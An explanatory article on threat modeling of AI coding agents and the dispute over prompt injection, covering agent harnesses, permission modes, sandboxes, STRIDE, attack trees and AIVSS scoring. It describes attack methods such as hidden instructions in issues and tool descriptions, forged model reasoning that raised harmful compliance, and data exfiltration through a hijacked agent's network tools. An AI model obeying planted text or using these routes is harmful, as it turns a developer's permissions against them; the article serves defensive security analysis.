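# Structured threat modeling of AI coding agents and the dispute over prompt injection

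## Coding agents, prompt injection and threat modeling in brief

A coding agent is an AI model that reads files, runs commands and changes code in a loop, with some or all of a developer's access to a computer. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two examples. Earlier coding assistants suggested the next few lines for the programmer to accept, while an agent takes on a whole task, such as finding the cause of a reported bug, fixing it and testing the fix. Some of the text an agent reads along the way comes from strangers, who may be able to redirect the agent by planting instructions in it. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection. Practitioners disagree about how much prompt injection matters. Threat modeling, which means setting out what a system protects, who might attack it and by what routes, is a way to find the assumptions they disagree on.

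### The agent loop

An agent consists of a model, which produces only text, and a surrounding program called a harness. The harness supplies tools, which are functions that open a file, search a project or run a command. When the model requests a tool, the harness runs it and adds the output to the text the model reads. The model then uses all of that text to write its next request. According to Anthropic's *Agent loop*, the cycle "repeats until the task is complete".

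Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* illustrates this with a user who asks the agent to fix failing tests. The agent might run the tests, read the error output, search for the relevant source files, read them, edit them and run the tests again. A longer task can chain dozens of such steps. The agent follows no fixed order, because the result of each step shapes its choice of the next. This makes it useful on problems its makers never saw, but a misleading error message in the second step can also change every later step.

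Coding agents read more than code. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, lists other sources, including issues (bug reports and requests filed on a project's page), pull requests (proposed changes to its code), review comments, documentation, release notes for third-party packages, error logs and web pages. It also lists replies from outside services, which many agents reach through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. On a public project, anyone with an account can usually file an issue. Agents also load standing instructions from files inside the project, such as CLAUDE.md, so an attacker who alters one of these files influences every later session.

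An agent's reach is wider still. Claude Code can use the files in its project and, according to Anthropic, any command the user could run from the terminal. A developer's machine typically also holds passwords, cloud access keys and keys to other servers, and it has a network connection that an agent could use to send them elsewhere. OWASP therefore compares a hijacked agent that has full permissions and needs no approvals to a compromised workstation. Some agents run instead on a company's build servers, where they review changes proposed by outsiders while holding the secrets the company uses to release its software.

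### Direct and indirect prompt injection

A conventional program can keep commands and data apart. A well-built database application, for example, sends a customer's name to the database separately from the command, so nothing typed into the name field can run as a command. A language model's context window, the text it works from at any moment, instead holds the user's requests, the developer's instructions, file contents and command output in one stream. Developers label the parts of the stream by origin and train models to give the user's words priority over text that arrives through a tool. But this priority is a learned tendency, and nothing in the model's design enforces it the way a database enforces the separation of commands and data.

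That tendency can fail. Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that models go by the style of a passage more than its label, so text written like a model's own private reasoning can override its training. The software developer Simon Willison's weblog collection, *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, includes a summary of their research.

*Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) distinguishes two forms of the attack. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types malicious instructions into the main input channel, as when someone tries to talk a chatbot out of its rules. An attacker who hijacks a coding agent this way on their own laptop gains little that they did not already have. In indirect prompt injection, the malicious instructions are in outside content that the agent reads while working.

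In OWASP's example of the indirect form, an attacker files an issue with instructions hidden in its text. When a developer later asks the agent to fix that issue by number, the agent reads the issue and follows the hidden instructions. The attacker needs no password or direct access to the developer's computer. The developer has made an ordinary request and may have had no chance to notice the instructions, since text in a document can be invisible on the page and still reach the model. The agent acts with the developer's permissions on the developer's files and credentials, so the developer is the victim, and their good intentions offer no protection. Security engineers have long used the term "confused deputy" for a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its legitimate authority.

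Maloyan and Namiot sort attackers' possible aims into theft of code or credentials, insertion of malicious code, wider access, disruption, and lasting access to the system. Accidents, such as an agent deleting the wrong files, involve no attacker. Willison treats them as a separate safety problem and worries about them less. The distinction matters when reading claims about safeguards, because many safeguards address both attacks and accidents, and a good record on one is little evidence of a good record on the other.

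### Threat, vulnerability, likelihood, impact and risk

The vocabulary of the dispute comes from general security practice. Suppose a household keeps a spare key under the flowerpot by its front door.

The hidden key is a vulnerability, which the glossary entry *vulnerability* from NIST, the US government's standards institute, defines as a weakness that a threat source could exploit or trigger. Brooklyn College's *Information Security* describes a threat as a scenario of potential harm, such as a burglar lifting the pot and walking in. Likelihood is the chance that this happens. Impact is what the household loses if it does, which may be a family's jewellery, or almost nothing if the door belongs to an empty shed. NIST's glossary entry *risk* describes risk as typically a function of an event's adverse impact and its likelihood, but doesn't specify the function. Many analysts multiply the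 two or place them on a grid.

IEEE's *Vulnerability* points out that a weakness does no harm unless someone is able to exploit it and has a way to reach it. Two neighbours can therefore agree about the key and still disagree about the risk, because one is thinking of the quiet street, where nobody has reported a burglary in years, and the other of the contents of the house. They may also favour different controls, meaning measures that reduce the danger. Moving the key makes a burglary less likely, while putting the jewellery in a bank reduces the loss but not the likelihood.

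For a coding agent, the vulnerability is the model's tendency to follow planted text, and one threat is that an outsider files an issue to steal a developer's cloud keys. Under one of the definitions NIST collects, likelihood depends on both how easy a weakness is to exploit and how often attackers are currently trying. A laboratory test in which researchers attack an agent a thousand times can help estimate how easy the weakness is to exploit, but not how often attackers are trying.

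### What threat modeling is

Threat modeling is a way to make such judgments systematically before an incident forces them. The Threat Modeling Manifesto, a statement of principles published by fifteen practitioners in 2020, defines it in the section *What is threat modeling?* as analyzing representations of a system to highlight concerns about security and privacy. The Manifesto organises this work around four questions.

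The first question, "What are we working on?", calls for a description, usually a diagram. For a coding agent, it would show what the agent reads, what it can change and where text from outsiders enters. The second, "What can go wrong?", calls for a list of threats, which analysts can draw up with aids such as the STRIDE checklist and attack tree diagrams. The third is "What are we going to do about it?" According to a University of Wisconsin–Madison course text, each potential threat needs a way to avoid or prevent it, whether a new mechanism or a design change. The fourth is whether the job was good enough, and the same text says that answering it means going beyond the tool and the model.

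The Manifesto prescribes no single method. It holds that no one view of a system is ideal and that several representations may expose different problems. It also warns against focusing on adversaries, assets or techniques at the expense of the whole. Two analysts can therefore produce different models of the same agent without either making a mistake. Still, a written model, unlike an exchange of opinions, shows which attacker, assets and safeguards its maker had in mind. The safeguards on coding agents vary enormously, because the same product can run under close supervision or almost none.

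### Ways of running an agent

The most cautious arrangement requires a person to approve each action. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude Code's Manual mode shows a permission prompt before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. A looser mode lets the agent edit project files without asking but still prompts for most other commands. A stricter mode has the agent research and propose a plan before it may edit the source.

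Approval prompts are a weak safeguard when users don't pay attention to them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans. Anthropic takes the first figure as a sign that many people approve by reflex. The figure suggests this but doesn't prove it, since most prompts concern harmless routine commands that a careful reader would approve too. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had also written a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without asking.

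In automated checking, a second model reviews the agent's actions instead of the user. Claude Code calls this auto mode. Reading files and editing them inside the project folder mostly go ahead unreviewed, while a classifier, a model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked, checks most other actions. When Claude Code itself sends the classifier a request, it includes the user's messages, the agent's proposed actions and the project's CLAUDE.md file. It leaves out the web pages and other tool results that the agent has read, so that hostile text in them cannot influence the classifier directly. A separate probe scans those results for signs of an attack. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, an interactive session goes back to asking the user. Anthropic made auto mode the default on its individual and team plans in August 2026 and later extended it to interactive terminal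 sessions on every plan. Codex has a narrower counterpart, Auto-review, which according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* reviews only actions that would have needed approval anyway, such as a request to use a blocked network connection.

With no checks, commands execute as soon as the model issues them, with a few exceptions such as drastic deletions. Anthropic warns that this setting, bypassPermissions, offers "no protection against prompt injection" and tells users to confine it to isolated environments. Anthropic reported in August 2026, before the change of default took effect, that a quarter of interactive sessions started in this setting. Codex has a similar setting, which OpenAI labels dangerous.

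According to Anthropic's *Sandbox environments*, permission settings govern whether an action runs, while a sandbox restricts what the action can reach once it does. A sandbox can therefore be combined with any of the other arrangements. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes two boundaries, one around the directories that the agent may use and one around its network connections. An agent that has read a secret cannot send it anywhere if the network is closed, and an agent with an open connection has less to send if the secrets lie outside its directories. By default, Codex confines its changes to the current workspace and keeps the network off. For internal use, OpenAI allows the agent to contact expected destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones, according to its *Running Codex safely*.

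Sandboxes differ in what they cover. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands but not the agent's file-editing tools or its connections to outside services. To cover those too, the user has to run the whole program in an environment such as a container (an isolated compartment within the operating system) or a virtual machine. Anthropic warns that even then, an agent with any network access can leak anything it can read, and an agent that can write to a project can damage the project's code. If a developer later runs the damaged code outside the sandbox, its effects are no longer contained.

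### The dispute

Competent people reach opposite judgments about these same tools. Maloyan and Namiot argue that the architecture of agents must change to deal with prompt injection, because filters that search for suspicious text keep failing against attackers who adapt. Willison predicted that 2026 would bring "a challenger disaster for coding agents security", an allusion to the space shuttle lost in 1986. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher whose attacks on coding agents Willison follows closely, wants every unattended agent to run inside a sandbox with a restricted network and no access to the developer's keys. On the other side, Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic told Willison in the summer of 2026 that almost everyone at the company uses auto mode, and Wu added that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". Anthropic backed that confidence with test results and then with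 its choice of default.

The two camps agree on more than this suggests. Willison accepts that automated checks are better than asking people to approve each action, and Anthropic says that auto mode does not eliminate risk and still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. They disagree about whether a developer may reasonably leave such an agent, monitored only by a classifier, running on a machine that holds real credentials.

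## How a structured threat model of a coding agent is built

An analyst usually begins by drawing a diagram of the system. They then search the diagram for threats, work out how an attacker could carry them out, and rank them to decide which to deal with first. Each step has its own published techniques, most of them older than coding agents.

### The data-flow diagram and its trust boundaries

A threat model is usually drawn as a data-flow diagram. In Microsoft's *Threat Modeling*, the diagram has four kinds of element: processes (running programs), data stores (such as files and databases), interactors (the people and outside systems that deal with the program), and the data flows between them. Microsoft adds trust boundaries, the points where data or control passes between parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust. A typical one separates the public internet from a private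 network. According to Tufts University's *Overview of Threat Modeling*, the system may need to validate or block data that crosses a boundary. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* recommends including only enough detail to understand the system's security, and labeling each arrow with the type of data and the protocol that carries it.

OWASP has published a diagram for coding agents that shows six parties. The first three are the developer, the agent and the repository content that the agent reads. The fourth is the company that hosts the model, which receives code and context that can include passwords if the developer has a file of them open. The fifth is the MCP servers, outside services that an agent reaches through the Model Context Protocol, which supply tools and may handle credentials. The sixth is the CI/CD system, which automatically tests and releases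 a company's software and holds secrets belonging to the whole organisation.

The analyst considers what could cross each line. An MCP server, for example, sends the agent descriptions of its tools as well as answers to requests, and a malicious operator can hide instructions in those descriptions. The operator can also change what a tool does after the developer has approved it.

Deciding where to place trust boundaries takes judgment. *Threat Modeling*, by the training firm Shostack + Associates, describes a trust boundary as the limit of what is under your direct control. By that definition, a file of standing instructions such as CLAUDE.md is inside the boundary, because it belongs to the company's own project. But OWASP lists such files as an attack surface, because an outsider's pull request or the agent itself can alter them.

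The context window causes a more basic problem. Engineers can normally put a check at a trust boundary, but the most important boundary for prompt injection is between an issue's text and the developer's request, which are both in the context window, inside a single box on the diagram.

Shostack + Associates' *The Four Question Framework* mentions state machines and message sequence diagrams as other ways to draw a system. A sequence diagram shows events in order, which is useful for modeling an agent because what the agent reads in one step affects what it does in the next.

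### The six STRIDE categories

A checklist helps the analyst think of what could go wrong at each part of the diagram. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised the best-known one, STRIDE, at Microsoft in 1999. Each letter stands for a kind of threat that violates one property a secure system should have. *STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) reinterprets the categories for AI systems and gives an example of each.

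| Category | Property it violates | Example from Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing: posing as someone or something else | Authenticity | A service that claims to offer free access to a well-known model records the private code its users send |
| Tampering: altering data or code | Integrity | An attacker plants triggers in training data that later make the model misclassify inputs |
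| Repudiation: denying an action that nobody can prove | Non-repudiation | Someone disables the model's logs, so nobody can trace a harmful output to its cause |
| Information disclosure: revealing secrets | Confidentiality | Repeated queries to a medical model reconstruct patients' data |
| Denial of service: making a system unusable | Availability | Specially designed inputs drive up the model's energy use and response time |
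| Elevation of privilege: gaining powers one should not have | Authorization | A role-play prompt gets a model to produce content its safety training forbids |

Most of these examples concern a model or its training data rather than an agent at work. OWASP's document on AIVSS, its scoring system for agents, has more relevant examples. An attacker can cause a denial of service by steering an agent into repeatedly calling a resource-intensive tool. Faulty logging across several agents running in parallel can make it impossible to reconstruct an incident, which is a repudiation problem.

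Analysts don't always put the same threat in the same STRIDE category. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz put indirect prompt injection under elevation of privilege, which fits the confused deputy problem, since an outsider gains the use of someone else's permissions. Bowers, Khapre and Kalita (2025), in *Analyzing Code Injection Attacks on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Development*, modelled a team of agents that write, review and test code. They classed the insertion of malicious code as spoofing. They used tampering for manipulating the team's reasoning so that it approves code it should reject. Inserting code into someone's program looks more like tampering, but spoofing makes sense if the label describes how the attacker got in, which they associate with phishing and impersonation.

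The label matters little to an analyst who only wants to avoid overlooking a threat, but it matters more if it determines the remedy. The standard remedy for spoofing is to check identities more carefully, which doesn't stop hidden instructions in an issue filed from a genuine account.

### Attack trees

An attack tree shows how an attacker might combine steps and which route is cheapest, which STRIDE's list of threats does not. In *Attack Trees*, Schneier (1999) explained the method with the example of opening a safe. The attacker's goal is at the top of the tree, and below it are four ways to reach it: pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install the safe badly so that it is easy to open later. Learning the combination branches again into finding it written down and getting it from the owner.

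The four ways to open the safe form an OR node, because any one of them is enough. Eavesdropping on the owner is an AND node, since the attacker has to listen in on a conversation and also get the owner to say the combination during it.

The analyst gives a value to each leaf, meaning each step at the bottom of the tree, and works upwards. If the values are simply "possible" and "impossible", an OR node is possible when at least one of its branches is, and an AND node only when all of them are. If the values are costs, the rules are:

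cost of an OR node = cost of its cheapest branch

cost of an AND node = sum of the costs of its branches

In Schneier's example, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is to bribe the person who knows the combination, for $20,000. Only OR nodes lie between the bribe and the goal, so opening the safe also costs $20,000. If the company raises this person's pay and a bribe then costs $80,000, the cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000. The attacker switches to the next cheapest route, which Schneier presumes is hiring thugs to make threats. Raising pay further would not make the safe more expensive to open unless the company also did something about threats.

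Schneier's tree for PGP, an email encryption program, illustrates a similar point. Recording a victim's keystrokes would be much easier than breaking even the shorter encryption keys, although users worried about key length.

The values depend on who is attacking. Schneier notes that bored graduate students are unlikely to resort to bribery or blackmail, while organised criminals may accept the risk of jail. O'Reilly's *An Alternative* adds that cost estimates often assume an attacker who hires others. For a skilled intruder who works alone, the hours an attack takes may be a better measure than its cost in dollars.

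Money is also a poor measure for prompt injection, because writing a malicious issue costs almost nothing. The probability that the attack succeeds is more informative, and Schneier allows analysts to use probabilities as values. But probabilities combine differently from costs, and an AND node's probability is the product of its branches' probabilities only if the branches are independent. If an attack must get past two safeguards that each stop nine attempts in ten, multiplying gives a success rate of one in a hundred. The real rate could be close to one in ten if the wording that gets past the first safeguard usually gets past the second.

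Schneier recommends that an analyst building an attack tree pass it to other people to add attacks, possibly over several months, and concedes that the analyst may still have forgotten one.

### Ranking threats with DREAD and CVSS

DREAD ranks threats by having an analyst give each one five ratings from 1 to 10 and add them up. Damage is how much harm the attack would do, reproducibility is how reliably it works when repeated, and exploitability is how little effort or skill it takes. The last two cover how many users it would affect and how easily an attacker could discover the weakness. The total can hide important differences. A devastating attack rated 10 for damage and 5 for everything else scores 30, the same as a nuisance rated 2 for damage and 7 for everything else. Reproducibility is also hard to rate for an agent, since the same planted text may work on one run and fail on the next.

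CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, is the software industry's usual measure of how severe a weakness is, on a scale from 0 to 10. In version 4.0 the analyst answers eleven basic questions. Five concern how hard the weakness is to exploit:

- From where can the attacker reach it, for example over the internet or only from a local network?
- How complex is the attack?
- Does it depend on special conditions in the target?
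- What access must the attacker already have?
- Must another person do something for the attack to work?

For the other six metrics, the analyst rates the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, first in the vulnerable system and then in any other systems the attack reaches through it. For an agent, the harm to other systems can matter more, and OWASP tells analysts to consider everything a compromised agent could reach through its tools and other agents. To combine the ratings from all the metrics, CVSS 4.0 sorts the possible combinations into groups that experts have ranked by severity, then adjusts each group's score for the particular combination, instead of using a short formula. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are High, and scores of 9.0 or above are Critical.

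The result depends on how the analyst describes the attack. In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker uses prompt injection to gradually shift an online assistant's goals until it gives inaccurate answers. OWASP rates the attack as complex and its harm as low, which gives a CVSS score of only 2.1. It also rates the attack as requiring another person's involvement because the attacker must keep up a dialogue. CVSS counts only people other than the attacker, so a stricter analyst would say no one else is involved and treat the weakness as easier to exploit.

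### How AIVSS adjusts the score for agents

OWASP argues that agents need a separate scoring system because an agent acts by itself and has tools, so it can turn a minor flaw into a serious one. The project released version 0.8 of this system, AIVSS, in March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). The analyst starts from the flaw's CVSS score, then rates ten characteristics of the agent as 0 (absent), 0.5 (limited) or 1 (full).

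| Factor | What the analyst judges | What earns a full mark |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Whether the agent can act without a person's approval | It acts alone in live or critical systems |
| Tools | How many tools it has and how powerful they are | Broad, high-authority tools |
| Language | How far ordinary language controls it | Prompts directly drive its plans and tool use |
| Context | How far its surroundings shape its decisions | It decides by itself from a broad range of signals |
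| Non-determinism | How much its actions vary for the same input | High variance with weak safeguards |
| Opacity | Whether anyone can trace why it acted | Nobody can |
| Persistence | How long it remembers | Memory lasts from one session to the next |
| Identity | Whether it can change roles while running | It takes on roles or crosses between customers' systems |
| Multi-agent | How far it works with other agents | Complex coordination |
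| Self-modification | Whether it can change its own goals, tools or code | It can alter its tools or control flow, or generate and run code |

The analyst then makes two more judgments. The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers already exploit the weakness, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated a working attack, and 0.50 if the weakness is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or absent safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones, and 0.67 for strong ones that someone has validated and that work consistently. The score follows from two steps:

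uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

For the assistant with the shifting goals, the ten factors sum to 6.5, and OWASP assumes a demonstrated attack and no effective safeguards. The uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97, or about 4.98. Adding this to 2.1 gives 7.1, which raises the weakness from Low to High. In such a case, OWASP advises restricting the agent, for instance by shortening its memory or supervising it more, because the danger comes mainly from how people have deployed it.

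Small judgments can change that result. OWASP gives the assistant a full mark for self-modification because the attacker's conversation alters the assistant's goals. But under OWASP's own rubric, the full mark is only for agents that can alter their tools or control flow, or generate and run code. With half a mark, the score would be 6.7, which is Medium.

Safeguards have a larger effect. In another OWASP example, an attacker feeds malicious instructions to an agent that can reach a company's internal coding tools. The score is 9.9 without effective safeguards, but would be 8.2 with partial ones and 6.6 with strong ones. No weakness with strong safeguards can score above 6.7, so none can count as High. Two practitioners who disagree only about whether a classifier is a partial or a strong safeguard can therefore put the same threat in different severity bands. OWASP describes the 0.67 multiplier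 for strong safeguards as provisional. The system's designers agreed on it, and the project plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their safeguards work.

The formula has also changed. Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) used version 0.5 in *Beyond the Mandate* to assess a protocol that lets AI agents make payments. That version averaged the CVSS score and the factor sum before applying the multipliers. One threat they assessed had a CVSS score of 8.3 and a factor sum of 6.5, and its final score was 7.2, lower than its CVSS score. The version 0.8 formula gives 9.4 for the same two numbers, which is rated Critical. The two versions define one of the ten factors differently, but the change of formula accounts for the jump.

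Version 0.8 also pushes scores towards the top of the scale. OWASP works through ten examples, all without effective safeguards. CVSS rates three as Critical and four as Medium or Low, while AIVSS rates seven as Critical and three as High. The AIVSS ratings are therefore less useful to an analyst deciding which threat to deal with first.

OWASP warns analysts not to average AIVSS scores or read much into decimals, because the difference between 5 and 6 may not mean the same as the difference between 9 and 10. The same objection applies to the AIVSS formula, which adds ratings of 0, 0.5 and 1 and so treats half a point for memory as equal to half a point for autonomy.

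### Threat-modeling methods made for agents

Several groups have concluded that STRIDE needs more than new scores. Their reasons differ, and so do their remedies.

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz argue that STRIDE suits deterministic software, in which the same input always produces the same result. An AI system can have secure code and still misbehave because of its training data. They keep STRIDE's six categories but change what each one covers. They also score risk by multiplying likelihood by impact, each rated from 1 to 5, and treat a score of 20 or more as critical.

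They tested the method on one chatbot in a sandbox and used it to identify indirect prompt injection through customers' emails as a likely threat, with a score of 20. They then attacked the chatbot with 50 malicious prompts, ran each one three times, and added safeguards that cut the attacks' success rate from 80% to 15%. This is evidence that the safeguards helped against those prompts, but it is weak evidence for the method, because they didn't compare it with ordinary STRIDE or with an analyst who used no checklist, and prompt injection was already a well-known danger.

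In *ASTRIDE*, Bandara, Hass and colleagues (2025) add a seventh category, A, for attacks specific to AI agents, including prompt injection, unsafe tool use and memory poisoning. They also automate threat modeling because, they argue, the conventional process takes a lot of expert labour. Three AI models that can interpret images examine a diagram of the system, and a fourth model merges their findings.

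They trained and tested the models on about 1,200 diagrams that a program had generated along with the answers. They report that the models' errors fell during training, with signs of overfitting, meaning that a model has partly memorised its examples. In one sample result, a model found only prompt injection in a diagram before training, but afterwards it also found memory poisoning and unsafe tool use. They conclude that ASTRIDE makes threat identification significantly more accurate, but they don't report how many threats it found, missed or invented. Aviv and colleagues considered both ASTRIDE and STRIDE-AI for their own comparison but found no public materials that would let them reproduce either analysis.

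MAESTRO, from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, changes the diagram itself by dividing an agent system into seven layers: the foundation model, data operations, the agent framework, deployment infrastructure, evaluation and monitoring, security and compliance, and the wider ecosystem of agents and people. The analyst then looks for threats that arise between the layers. Huang explains in *Coding Agent Security* that this suits coding agents because the attack is a combination of everyday events: someone files an issue, a maintainer hands it to the agent, the agent reads it, and at the end the agent uploads its work.

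Huang contrasts this with STRIDE, which he says was built to reason about a single system boundary. That is too harsh, since Shostack + Associates note that ordinary threat-modeling diagrams often have more than one boundary. Huang also has a stake in the matter, since he wrote the Cloud Security Alliance's account of MAESTRO and a company that sells access controls for AI agents sponsored the article.

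Aviv and colleagues compared the two methods more directly. They used MAESTRO to compile a list of 48 threats to the payment protocol. They then ran STRIDE-GPT, a tool that uses a language model to carry out a STRIDE analysis, once on each of five ways to set up the protocol. Its output covered 32 of the 48 threats fully or partly and added no new ones. Two outside annotators reviewed the 16 missing threats and eventually agreed that all were valid and distinct. This suggests that an automated STRIDE analysis misses threats. It doesn't show that STRIDE itself is the cause, because the researchers compiled the MAESTRO list themselves, while the STRIDE results came from single runs of a tool. The study also examined a payment protocol, not a coding agent.

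OWASP's lists are simpler to use. More than 100 practitioners contributed to its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, published in December 2025. According to Huang, who helped lead the project, the first six entries are goal hijacking, tool misuse, abuse of identity and privilege, supply-chain compromise, unexpected code execution, and the poisoning of memory and context. The AIVSS document has its own list of ten core risks, which experts ranked by severity. It puts tool misuse first and manipulation of an agent's goals and instructions last, whereas the *Top 10* starts with goal hijacking. OWASP acknowledges that the categories overlap, and an attack that begins by manipulating an agent's goals often ends in the misuse of its tools. The lists are useful reminders of what experienced people worry about, but they don't measure the risks they rank.

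### What the analyst still has to decide

An analyst has to set the scope of the threat model before any of these techniques can produce a result. In two of OWASP's scoring examples, an attacker gives an agent malicious instructions. The attack has a CVSS score of 9.4 when the agent can reach internal coding tools, and 2.1 when it only makes an assistant give inaccurate answers. Much of the gap comes from what the analyst counts as within the agent's reach. For a coding agent on a developer's laptop, that could be one project folder or every system the laptop's keys can open.

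The analyst is equally free to choose the attacker. Bowers and colleagues assume someone who already has full access to the code their agents produce, such as an insider. In OWASP's example of a malicious issue, the attacker is an outsider who needs only an account. A safeguard that is adequate against the outsider may be useless against the insider, so an assessment of the safeguard means little unless the analyst names the attacker.

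Likelihood is the hardest part to settle. Schneier's method lets analysts enter the chance that someone will attempt an attack, but they have to find that number elsewhere. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz rate likelihood by how much skill and equipment an attack takes, and they acknowledge that their scores rely heavily on the analyst's judgment. Neither DREAD nor the basic CVSS questions cover how often attackers try.

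AIVSS comes closest with its threat multiplier, but the value is almost the same for an attack that researchers have demonstrated (0.97) as for one that criminals are using (1.00). OWASP's reason is that prompt injections are usually in plain language, so anyone can copy them, and that AI can quickly turn a published description into a working attack. This is a prediction about what attackers will do, and it may be right. But an analyst who accepts that the attacks work in the laboratory and believes that criminals seldom attempt them can lower the uplift by only 3%.

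## The case that prompt injection of coding agents is a serious, unsolved risk

People who hold this view argue that nobody can tell in advance which planted text will work. Even if most attacks fail, they say, a developer should assume that some will succeed and ask how much damage a hijacked agent could do.

### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, gave the best-known account of when a hijacked agent becomes dangerous. An attacker can steal data through an agent that can access private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can send information out. In an attack tree, this theft would be an AND node with these three conditions as branches, so removing any one condition blocks the theft.

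Coding agents often have access to a developer's code and keys, read text written by strangers, and have a way to send data out. Any tool that makes a web request can send data out, even one that only loads an image.

A single add-on can supply the whole combination. Willison's example is GitHub's official MCP server, which connects agents to the site where many projects keep their code. It could read issues filed by strangers, open the user's private projects, and create pull requests that exposed what it found there.

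Willison listed 17 cases of this kind of weakness in AI products, going back to April 2023. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route through which data could leave. But no vendor can do this for users who combine tools from several vendors, and Willison advises those users to avoid the combination entirely.

The trifecta describes only data theft. An attacker who wants to slip malicious code into a project doesn't need private data or a way to send it out, because changing the project's code is the agent's job. An agent that lacks one of the three elements can still do serious harm.

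### The argument from mechanism

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that the comparison is misleading, because language models have no equivalent of the separate channels that protect a database. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the agency as saying that inside a model "there is only ever 'next token'", meaning the next fragment of text to predict. The agency thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way programmers can SQL injection.

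The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* advises designers to treat a model as "inherently confusable" and to consider the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to its tools. In *Living dangerously with Claude* (2025), Willison similarly advises assuming that anyone who gets text into the context window fully controls what the agent does next. Models actually ignore a lot of planted text, but under this rule analysts should assume that the attack always succeeds and check which safeguards still work.

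Willison also explains why a good filter isn't enough. Vendors advertise products that catch 95% of attacks, but he writes that in web security "95% is very much a failing grade". One reason is that attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker would probably succeed within 14 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, because a filter that stops one message will probably stop close copies of it, and each failure gives the defender a chance to notice. But attackers can easily vary the wording of their messages.

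This reasoning shows that nothing guarantees the separation of instructions from data, but not how often the separation fails, which could be very rarely.

### The role-confusion study

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) investigated how the separation fails. Developers label each passage of text with a role, such as user, tool output or the model's own reasoning. A model could resist a malicious web page by recognising that the page is tool output and ignoring any commands in it, which would work even against new attacks. It could also recognise that a command resembles attacks from its training, but that would work only against familiar attacks.

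To find out which defence the models use, the researchers had an AI model write forged reasoning that imitated the target model's private reasoning and gave excuses for complying with a harmful request. They added these forgeries to 313 harmful requests and sent the requests to six OpenAI models. Without the forgeries, the models complied with at most 4% of requests. With them, the three GPT-5 models complied with 17% to 52%, and the other three with more than 80%. Absurd excuses worked almost as well as plausible ones (60% against 63%), which suggests that the models weren't evaluating the excuses.

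The researchers then had an AI model rewrite each forgery to keep its argument but remove the mannerisms of model reasoning. The attacks' success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The labels were the same in both versions, so the change in style caused the drop.

In that experiment the attacker was the chatbot's user, so the prompt injection was direct. Another experiment was closer to how a coding agent works. The researchers gave an agent access to a command line and a file of secrets, then asked it to summarise a web page that contained hidden instructions to upload the file. Ordinary planted commands worked at most 2% of the time on every model but one, where they worked 26%. Adding forged reasoning raised the success rate to between 56% and 70% on every model.

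Ye and colleagues also measured how models represent roles internally. They wrapped passages of ordinary web text in each of five role labels and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal activity. Because the wording was the same under every label, the classifier could learn only how the labels affected that activity. They then applied it to real conversations in four models. When they relabeled users' text as tool output, the classifier still gave it a 76% to 88% probability of being user text.

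This measure also predicted whether attacks would work. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the researchers kept the malicious request the same but varied the text around it. The attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group where the request registered least strongly as user text, and 70% in the group where it registered most strongly.

Ye and colleagues conclude that current defences rely on memorised attacks. Their results fit that explanation and give reason to distrust a high score against a fixed set of known attacks. But the low success rate of ordinary planted commands suggests that training on known attacks helps a lot. The internal measurements covered only four models, all of moderate size. The researchers leave open whether better training or design could make models separate roles reliably, so their study better supports calling prompt injection unsolved than calling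 it unsolvable.

### The normalization of deviance

In Embrace The Red's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, Johann Rehberger argues that the small number of disasters so far shouldn't reassure anyone about coding agents. The essay takes its title phrase from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who used it for the decisions that led to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Wright (2025) recounts in *Normalization of Deviance* that NASA officials repeatedly approved flights despite known erosion of the shuttle's O-rings, which are rubber seals. Earlier flights had survived the erosion, so officials came to accept it as normal.

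Rehberger sees the same pattern in companies that let a model's unreliable output trigger consequential actions. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, and the companies gradually reduce human oversight. In a passage Willison quotes, Rehberger writes that they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

Someone could make this argument about any harm that hasn't happened. A person who feared that lifts were about to start falling could describe every safe ride as another step towards complacency. If a disaster and a year without one both count as support for the warning, nothing could count against it. The argument therefore needs evidence of danger besides the absence of disasters.

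In the Challenger case, that evidence was the eroded seals, while the imaginary warning about lifts has no such evidence. For AI agents, the evidence is the attacks researchers have demonstrated on many products, along with a few real incidents, such as the compromise of the coding agent Cline in early 2026.

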